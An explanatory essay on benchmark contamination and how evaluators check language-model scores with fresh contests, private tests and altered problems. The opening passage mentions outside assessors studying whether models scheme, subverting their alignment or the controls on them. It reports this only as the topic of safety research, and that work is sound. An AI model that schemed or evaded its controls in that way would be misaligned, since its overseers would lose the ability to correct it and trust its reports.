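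A company's report on itself still requires trust, and an outside assessor could partly reduce that need. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such assessors, though mainly to study safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gives their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, with no mention of overlap between training data and capability tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six staff members will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

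The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Anthropic has since given METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It is unclear whether they may search the training data, and even if they may, they would not necessarily compare it with benchmarks.

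The closest existing proposal is meant to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo Research argues that outside groups should routinely assess how a company trained a model after pretraining. The assessors could examine the finetuning datasets and reinforcement learning problems. Practice material for benchmarks would be in the same places, so they could also count how many of the problems duplicate test items.

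## Tests written after the model was trained

The simplest way around hidden training data is to use a *fresh test*, whose items were written or first published after the model's training ended and so cannot be in the training data. A model that does as well on a fresh test as on an older test of the same kind did not get its older score by having seen the items. If it does much worse on the fresh test, it may well have seen the older items, unless the new ones are harder.

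In a well-known early comparison of this kind, in March 2023, the software engineer Horace He tried the newly released GPT-4 on easy problems from CodeForces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve any of the twenty, the chance that its ten successes would all be old problems would have been 1 in 184,756. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but they would have to be much harder to explain a fall from ten to zero.

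### Separating exposure from difficulty

Most drops are far smaller than GPT-4's, and a modest change in difficulty could account for all of them. The estimate therefore needs a correction:

inflation = (model's old score − model's new score) − (drop expected from the change in difficulty).

Human scores on the old and new items can be used to estimate how much harder the new ones are. If people score 5 points lower on the new items, then 5 points of the model's drop probably reflect harder items, and only the rest counts as inflation. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers scores by about the same amount for people and models.

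The best-known application is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to know how inflated scores had become on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. It paid people to write similar problems without help from language models and kept 1,205 of them as a new test, GSM1k. One problem is to find the price at which someone who bought six shares at $40 each must sell them to make $24. The team matched the new problems to the old in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

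To compare difficulty, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new set than on the old one. If the two sets are equally hard, its old score was inflated by 6 points. However, the annotators were 7% faster on the new set, which suggests that it is easier. If Phi-2, which solved a little over half of the problems, should have improved by the same proportion, its score would have risen by about 4 points, and the inflation would be 10 points. The 6-point estimate is safer because speed under time pressure is a different measure from accuracy, and the annotators differed so much from one another that a gap of 0.29 problems could easily be chance. For a single model, the uncertainty about how much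 the score should have changed is therefore nearly as large as the inflation itself.

The pattern across models is more convincing. The largest drops were 8 points. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models, whatever their size, did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. If the new problems had been harder in a way the annotators missed, the leading models should have dropped too, although small changes in difficulty have little effect on models that already solve nearly every problem.

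The leading models' results have two obvious explanations. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the old ones made no difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean toward the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. This evidence comes from only one company, but it fits the rest of the data, in which even models with inflated scores could solve many of the problems they had not seen. Phi-2, for example, solved more than half of them.

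The drop also includes any advantage that fails to carry over to new items, whether or not it came from copied test items. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, on the theory that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign the text higher probability, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most inflated models, assigned it fairly low probability, and its developers had trained it partly on synthetic judgments of each step of a solution. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. A developer can also inflate a score without exposing a model to the test, by training several versions and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark.

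Developers can run such comparisons themselves. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that some leakage is inevitable and chooses its method case by case, depending on whether it can create variants of equal difficulty, which is hard for many tests. Another option is to ask experts how hard each problem is. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines two sets of difficulty ratings to put problems from different mathematics contests on one scale. One set is by Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team.

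### New contest problems

Writing 1,205 matched problems is expensive, and the problems are new only to models that have already finished training. Mathematics contests provide new problems free every year, along with the results of thousands of human contestants. The MathArena project, run mainly from ETH Zurich, tests models on each contest within hours or days of its release. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. By 2026 the collection had grown to 1,734 items, according to Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*.

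The project's main test for inflation uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong US high school students take each February. It has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Many developers used AIME 2024 as a benchmark, and it had been online for a year when AIME 2025 took place.

To correct for difficulty, Balunovic and colleagues matched the scores of human contestants at the same rank in the two years. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 2024 exam and 60% on the 2025 exam. Suppose also that a score of 60% in 2025 put a student ahead of 98% of contestants, and that a student ahead of 98% in 2024 had scored 67%. The exam was then 7 points harder for students of that standard, and the other 13 points of the model's drop count as inflation. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

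Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction the most, by about 40%, but solved only a third of the 2025 problems. On the HMMT, a harder contest organized by students at Harvard and MIT, the gap between years was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that the HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

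The finding for AIME is probably right in general, but the size of the gap is uncertain. All the models answered the same 30 problems from each year, and they score lower on some topics than others, averaging 69% on number theory in the 2025 contests but 49% on combinatorics. If one year's exam had more problems of the kinds that are hard for models, every model would do worse that year, and the human results would not necessarily show it. That could explain part of a gap common to many models, but not why QwQ-32B-Preview had a far larger gap on the same exams.

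The project's date-based method also depends on when a model last changed. A company can update a model behind a paid service without telling anyone, and Balunovic and colleagues concede that in theory the company could add the new problems to the training data before the test. In practice it would have only a few hours or days to do so. This isn't possible for a model whose weights were public before the contest. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, so nobody could have added AIME 2025, held the next month, to its closed training data. R1 solved 70% of that exam.

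### When a new problem has an old twin

A problem can be new to its author and still resemble one that someone posted years ago. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI search tool, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar ones online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

Some of these matches are much closer than others. The first AIME problem asks in which number bases the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Anyone who has solved the Quora question can solve the AIME problem by writing its two numbers in terms of *b*. Another match, from a mathematics forum, is also about one expression dividing another, but the expressions differ and only the method is the same. If only close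 equivalents count, fewer than eight of the problems had a match online.

Taking all eight at face value shows how much they could matter. In the earlier calculation, a model that only recalls gets 90% of exposed items right and 10% of the others. With *q* = 8/30, its expected score is

(8/30 × 0.9) + (22/30 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

A model that reasons gets 90% right, so one correct answer favors reasoning by about 3 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if there had been no exposure.

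An evaluator who knows which eight problems have old versions can leave them out. The whole score is also far more informative than a single answer. OpenAI's o3-mini came out days before the exam and solved 87% of the problems at its highest setting, slightly more than the top 1% of human contestants (84%). If it had relied on recall alone, its expected score would have been 31%. Even if o3-mini had got all eight suspect problems right from memory, it would still have had to solve 18 of the other 22. To explain its score by recall alone, a critic has to suppose that about 29 of the 30 problems had close equivalents in the training data, but a web search found at most eight.

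The true number could be higher than eight, since post-training may use problems that are not on the web. But OpenAI did not know what the 2025 exam would contain when it was preparing o3-mini in 2024, so it could only have prepared close equivalents of nearly all 30 problems by covering the whole field of AIME problems very densely. That would be heavy practice on a type of problem rather than having seen the test.

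### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

AIME requires only a final number. Olympiads require written proofs, which are harder to get right by luck or partial resemblance. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each set six problems worth seven points apiece. The same contests, with new problems each year, provide a series of fresh tests:

| Contest | Model | Score | Who graded |
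|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | just under 25% | human experts |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | human experts |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | three AI models |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | three AI models |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | three AI models |

The first row comes from *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tested models starting within hours of the exam's release. The other models it tested scored under 5%. In July 2025, an unreleased version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold medal standard at the IMO, but publicly available models were well behind. Five of them failed to produce a single completely correct solution in MathArena's test, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Gemini got the 32% in the table by writing 32 proofs for each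 problem and selecting the one it rated best. A judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

The 2026 results are from Enterprise DNA, a training company, which reports that MathArena ran the test shortly after the contest ended on March 22. By then MathArena had replaced its human graders with a jury of three AI models, so the 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable. But lenient grading probably doesn't explain much of the rise, because the same jury gave Claude Opus 4.6 less than half the points.

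Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 96.7% on the same exam, up from its predecessor's 69.3%. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary published on the day of the release, treats contamination as "ruled out" because the exam was held after the training cutoff, the date after which no material entered the training data. That conclusion depends on the cutoff date being right, which only Anthropic can check. Testing a model within hours of an exam requires much less trust in the developer than testing one released two months later.

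By the summer of 2026, even a model with downloadable weights could score high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 of 42 points. Gold required 29, and the median contestant scored 16.

Vals AI, an independent testing company, gave models the six programming problems from each of three years of informatics olympiads, partly to check for contamination. It reports that the 2026 problems were published after the models had finished training and were the hardest set for many of them. A lower score on that set could therefore mean either that the problems were harder or that the models had seen the older ones in training. The two leading models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% in every year, so their results show no drop that would suggest exposure had inflated their scores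 on the older problems.

### Practice on the type of problem

These results refute the explanation that the leading models scored well by recalling the answers to particular test items, but not the claim that they had been trained heavily on problems of the same type. In the earlier experiment with murder mysteries, such training helped just as much on stories the model had not seen, so testing it on new stories would have shown no drop in its score.

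Models have probably practised heavily on olympiad mathematics. Decades of past problems with full solutions are online, and Google built olympiad-style benchmarks to help develop its system that won gold. MathArena's graders also saw what looked like side effects of training on tests with numerical answers. On the 2025 USAMO, some models drew a box around an entire proof, as if it were a final answer, or assumed that every problem had a numerical answer.

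Human contestants also practice for years, so the important question is how far the skill extends. In 2025 it did not extend very far, and a model's score on one new mathematics test was a poor guide to its score on another. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 92% of AIME 2025 and 83% of that year's HMMT, but earned only 6 of 42 points for its proofs on the IMO. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, solved 91% of AIME and earned 5 points on the IMO, partly because it often gave an answer with little argument. IMO problems are much harder than most AIME problems, which explains some of the gap, but not why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly worse than both models on AIME, earned more than twice as many IMO points as either.

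That gap had largely closed by the 2026 olympiads. Models may have become better at mathematical argument in general, or developers may have given them thousands of proofs to practice on, and the olympiad scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. One analyst at Epoch AI had argued that observers learned little from the gold medals of 2025, because public models such as o3-mini had much of the "raw material" for such problems months earlier and needed only minor improvements. On that view, new olympiad problems require familiar skills, so a high score mostly confirms that a model has become reliable at something it could nearly do before.

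A fresh test is more informative when its problems are unlike anything the developer is likely to have prepared for. Contests are a poor choice in that respect because developers know their format years in advance.

### Fifty unpublished calculations in physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems from current research whose answers nobody had published. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less, and most physicists could attempt only a fraction of the set. Each answer is a number or a list of numbers that would be very hard to guess.

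The researchers tested five AI agents, once with web access and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved.

| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent took each version of the test only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score cost less than $3 per problem.

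Most of the problems build on existing work. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, of a certain arrangement in four-dimensional spacetime. A 2020 paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions. To solve the problem, an agent must know or find the paper, derive the equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care at two points where this is difficult. A coauthor of the 2020 paper needed about a day.

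A model that merely reproduced the published work would use the five-dimensional formulas and get the wrong number. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made this mistake with the paper available on the web, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made the necessary changes. Because exposure to the closest published source would not have been enough to solve this problem, solving it is better evidence of reasoning than solving a contest problem that has a similar solution somewhere on the web.

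The agents clearly rely on memory. Many problems require detailed formulas from the research literature, and in most cases the researchers did not supply them. Scores barely changed when the agents lost access to the web, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. The agents therefore combine recalled formulas with new calculation, as a human expert who knows the field by heart would. This contradicts the view that models only repeat what they have read, but it does not show that they could solve the problems without having read the literature.

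Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage, because some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, and those conversations could conceivably have reached a developer's training data. At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems, but when the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. This is evidence against leakage, because a model repeating the contributors' leaked answers would have repeated their errors.

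The physicists call their collection "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known results by known methods. They left out important open questions because they advised contributors to publish those. A score of 49 out of 50 is strong evidence that a model with undisclosed training data can carry out unfamiliar calculations across a very wide field. The score doesn't measure whether the model can invent a method, for which proofs of open problems are more direct evidence.

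### Tests that stay private

Once a test's problems are public, later models may train on them, as could happen with the 50 physics problems now available for download. The alternative is to keep the problems secret. GSM1k was kept secret at first, with a promise to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated models with downloadable weights reached 95% on it.

A test is hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers. The GSM1k team had to send every problem to the companies' servers to test GPT-4 or Claude. The team believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but held back a small number of finished problems in case they did. If a later model did better on the problems already sent than on those held back, the team would have reason to suspect a leak. A test that has gone through a company's servers several times is less secure than one the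 company is receiving for the first time, even if neither has been on the web.

Epoch AI gave OpenAI access to FrontierMath, its private set of very difficult mathematics problems and one of the most cited tests of advanced reasoning. Balunovic and colleagues object that selective access of this kind creates "an uneven playing field". A company that can read the problems could benefit without training on them, by using them to choose which version of a model to release or to decide what kinds of practice problems to commission. The objection doesn't show that OpenAI did any of this, but outsiders comparing its scores with a competitor's have to allow for the possibility.

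Readers also have to trust the people who run private tests. Nobody else can look for faulty problems or repeat the grading, and the physics study shows that even experts' answers contain mistakes. Cost also limits the number of such tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions from dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

Keeping test items secret stops a developer from training a model on those items, but not on similar ones. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids. Its organizers publish some of the puzzles and keep others for official scoring. In November 2025 Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled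 mixture of the public training and test puzzles. It replaced its published chart with scores from the organizers' semi-private set, on which it had not trained. Training on the public test puzzles does not contaminate those scores, but the model had still practiced on the same type of puzzle. Readers know about that practice only because Anthropic corrected its own account.

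## Altered problems and invented rules

Evaluators who cannot see the training data can change a familiar problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong, instead of waiting for a new exam or keeping their problems secret. A *surface change* replaces the problem's names, numbers or wording but keeps its logic, while a *rule change* keeps the surface and alters the rules for solving it. Researchers often call a test with altered rules a counterfactual task.

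Suppose the original problem is "Ana has 27 stamps and buys 62 more. How many does she have?" The answer is 89. A surface change might give Tom 35 shells and 48 more, which makes 83. A rule change might keep 27 and 62 but treat them as base-9 numbers, which use only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, nine is written 10. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, adds up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, so the answer is 100. A model that had merely memorized "27 + 62 = 89" would get both altered versions wrong. Ananya reports that GPT-4 solved some problems like the base-9 version but did far better in ordinary arithmetic.

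Such changes make it matter much less whether the model has seen the original problems. In the earlier calculation, a model that only recalls got 90% of exposed items right but only 10% of the others. Once the remembered answer is wrong, that model would score at most 10%, however many originals it has seen. If a model that reasons still gets 90%, one correct answer favors reasoning over recall by at least 9 to 1, provided the altered version was not in the training data too.

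Failures are harder to interpret because an altered problem may require a skill the original didn't. Suppose a model reasons well but counts badly, so it solves only 30% of the altered problems. It fails 70% of them, while a model that only recalls fails about 90%, so a single failure favors recall by just 1.3 to 1.

### The dispute over letter strings

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 many such problems with six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong one and sorting the string. GPT-3 did better on average than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

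GPT-3 also beat 40 students on the Digit Matrices, three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the last cell. Webb and colleagues had invented these puzzles for the study, so they were sure GPT-3 had never seen the type. They concluded that it had an "emergent ability" to solve analogies, meaning one that appeared without direct training on the task. They also reported that GPT-3 did worse when they presented the letter problems differently, and that it was clearly worse than students at judging which of two stories was analogous to a third.

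In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that nobody had ruled out memorization. During peer review, Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string problems, which several web pages discuss. Hodel and West scrambled the alphabet and put the new order at the top of each problem. The new order began with *x y l k w b f z* and continued with *t n j r q a h*.

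They also moved letters by two places instead of one. In one problem, *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, since *b* comes two places after *k*, so *t n j r* should become *t n j a*. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six categories. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet.

GPT-3 kept roughly its old accuracy at removing repeated letters and at sorting. Hodel and West point out that in these two categories the answer contains only letters already in the string. But sorting depends on the order of the scrambled alphabet, so GPT-3 could make some use of an alphabet it had never seen.

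Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by using symbols instead. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

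Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices. When they moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols changed neither score much. The puzzles had been new to GPT-3, but this result suggests that the models' success depended on the layout. Filling in the last cell means continuing a sequence, which models learn to do in pretraining.

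In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models struggled with scrambled alphabets because they had trouble counting. *PNAS Nexus* published a revised version in 2025. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems. When asked how far apart two letters were in a scrambled alphabet, it answered correctly only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

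The researchers then let GPT-4 write and run code, without suggesting how to use it. It typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, worked out the rule from the positions and applied it. In the 2024 version of the study, it solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems, about as well as people. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, its score fell back to 22.5%.

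Hodel and West's problems had been online for months before the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, so Webb and colleagues ran two more tests. They made up a second scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did equally well on it. They also tried an older version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared. Without code, it did about as badly as the newer version. Recall of the published problems doesn't explain either result.

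Many of GPT-4's errors were also reasonable. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver must change *h r q a j* the same way. The expected rule is to sort the letters, which gives *j r q a h*. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives *h a q r j*. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, nearly the same share as among people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

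Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver needs only the idea of a "next" letter, and that GPT-4 understood this idea. It could always name the next letter in their altered alphabets, and named the previous one 97% of the time even where letters had moved. They add that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues agree that people don't solve the problems with code, but reply that people also recast unfamiliar problems as familiar ones.

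Both sides' measurements can be right, because naming a letter's neighbor is easier than measuring the distance between two letters. Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for failures on Hodel and West's two-place problems. It explains failures on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems less well, because those usually require only naming a letter's neighbor. But looking up letter positions helped GPT-4 with a newly scrambled alphabet, which would not have happened if it could only repeat familiar analogies.

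Each side also limits its claims. Webb and colleagues confine theirs to analogies and allow that in other areas, such as logic, models may depend on retrieving similar material. Hodel and West grant that even with access to the training data, it would be nearly impossible to prove that a problem wasn't in it. They also say that a model's doing better or worse than people neither proves nor disproves that it can reason. Lewis and Mitchell found that people also did badly on the hardest problems, scoring 26%, and they left the testing of models trained to reason to later work.

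A replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reproduced the original effects on the Digit Matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with downloadable weights. The replication used the original puzzles, which were public by then, so it is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones.

### The same alphabet in 2026

The best models no longer show the failures that started the dispute. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tests five recent models on 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. The table gives the percentage correct. The human score comes from Webb and colleagues' participants.

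| Solver | One-place problems | Two-place problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People | – | 51.5 |

Four of the five models beat the human score on two-place problems, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. However, Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, from a test set that had been public since 2023, so any of these models could have been trained on it. Scrambling a new alphabet takes seconds, and also testing the models on one would have made the result much more convincing.

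The low scores should also be read with caution. Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the problems that required correcting a wrong letter in a two-place string, and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. In 2024, GPT-4 with code had failed all ten problems of this kind, but each of its answers followed another valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of their models' errors may have been equally defensible.

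### New names and numbers in school problems

The best-known surface changes are in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems with the same steps as the originals. They also made a harder set, in which each problem contains a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. These are the scores, in percent, of five of the 25 models:

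| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered the models' scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. But GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point when both names and numbers changed, so its score on the original problems did not depend on remembered answers.

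The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Apart from that subtraction, it worked out the new sum correctly, so it was not reciting a stored answer. Nearly every number matters in school problems, and a model that has seen thousands of them may have learned to use every number it finds, which is a serious fault but a different one from recalling the problem.

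The smaller drops are also less certain than they look. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is as large as many of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact, and they acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under a test that also treats the original 100 problems as a sample.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. They used a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper described the ranges as closely matched. When they allowed for the larger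 numbers, the effect disappeared in four of the eight models.

A drop can be real even if it isn't statistically significant, and a few models still seem to have done worse for some reason other than larger numbers. Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its drop remained significant when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and it had also lost 6 points on Scale AI's newly written problems. Two different methods therefore suggest its GSM8K score was inflated.

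Newer models handle altered problems better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording, and only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

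### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler problem. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has three sisters, the answer is four, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each version to every model at least 30 times.

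Most 2024 models did badly. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. More strangely, GPT-4 almost always solved one version and almost never solved another, though only the numbers differed.

The researchers tested some obvious explanations for the failures by asking easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original question did well on these, so they could read the numbers, add and keep track of who was a girl, but had difficulty combining these steps. Recall does not explain the failures well either. A model could have learned a shortcut that happens to work for some numbers, but that would be a poor method rather than a memory of the problem.

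The study also shows how a published test can lose its value. The researchers released the problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The model solved nearly every version of the original problem but did much worse on a closely related one about Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspect that the original had leaked into the model's training data. To test this, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem but stayed poor on the unpublished problem.

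The experiment shows that leakage can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case. Anthropic would have had only about a month to pick up the problem in its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may instead have been capable enough to solve the original problem but not a somewhat different one.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long solutions, did better, but their results were uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A smaller model, built on Alibaba's Qwen and trained on R1's solutions, solved 73% of the competition problems in AIME 2024 but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this version and two harder ones, and their results changed little when the numbers in the problems changed.

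Nezhurina and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination for the two OpenAI models because the training data is closed. This is true, but it makes the test one-sided, since no result could count in favor of a closed-data model. Using new versions of the problems, written after a model's release, would make the test fair.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single altered score fits several explanations. They predict different results on further tests, which outsiders can run without the training data.

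| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Recall of the original problem | Wrong answers match the original answer. Scores fall when evaluators alter old, popular problems but not when they alter recent ones. |
| Weak counting or arithmetic | The model also fails simple tasks that need only this skill. Code or a calculator restores its score. |
| Misreading | The model cannot answer basic questions about the changed rules. Clearer wording restores its score. |
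| Practice on a published alteration | The model passes the published version but fails an unpublished one of equal difficulty. |
| A method that works generally | Scores hold up under several kinds of alteration that are new to the model. |

Changing both the surface details and the rule can also help. If a model answers 89 to the base-9 problem about 27 and 62, it may have remembered the sum, or it may have overlooked the instruction and added in base 10. Using 35 and 48 in base 9 distinguishes these explanations. The correct answer is 84, and an answer of 83 would mean that the model had calculated the sum, but in base 10.

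Comparing old and recent problems comes closest to isolating the effect of exposure. *GSM-SEM* (2026) used a program to rewrite benchmark problems, changing their content but not their answers. Fourteen leading models scored lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals, but the drop was negligible for a logic benchmark from mid-2024, and there was none for one released in November 2025. If rewriting had simply made problems harder, scores should have fallen on the newest benchmark too. Exposure to the older benchmarks would produce this pattern, but the benchmarks also test different skills, some of which may be more sensitive to rewriting.

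Success is easier to interpret when evaluators invent the alteration at the time of the test, since no model can have been trained on that exact version. But as with contest problems, developers can still train models on the same type of problem, and a model that had practiced on thousands of scrambled alphabets would probably handle a new one. To find out whether the skill extends beyond scrambled alphabets, evaluators would have to change something else, such as by replacing the letters with symbols or moving the blank, as Lewis and Mitchell did.

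## Claims that abilities emerge

Webb and colleagues called GPT-3's skill at analogies "emergent" because nobody had trained it directly on the task. Other researchers use the word for abilities that large models have and small ones lack, or for patterns that form when many copies of a model interact. Hidden training data makes some of these claims impossible to check but hardly affects others.

### What "emergent" means

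In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found at least four uses of "emergent" in research. They divided one, an ability that a model has without explicit training for it, into a strict and a loose version. The table lists the resulting five meanings and what an outsider would need in order to establish each.

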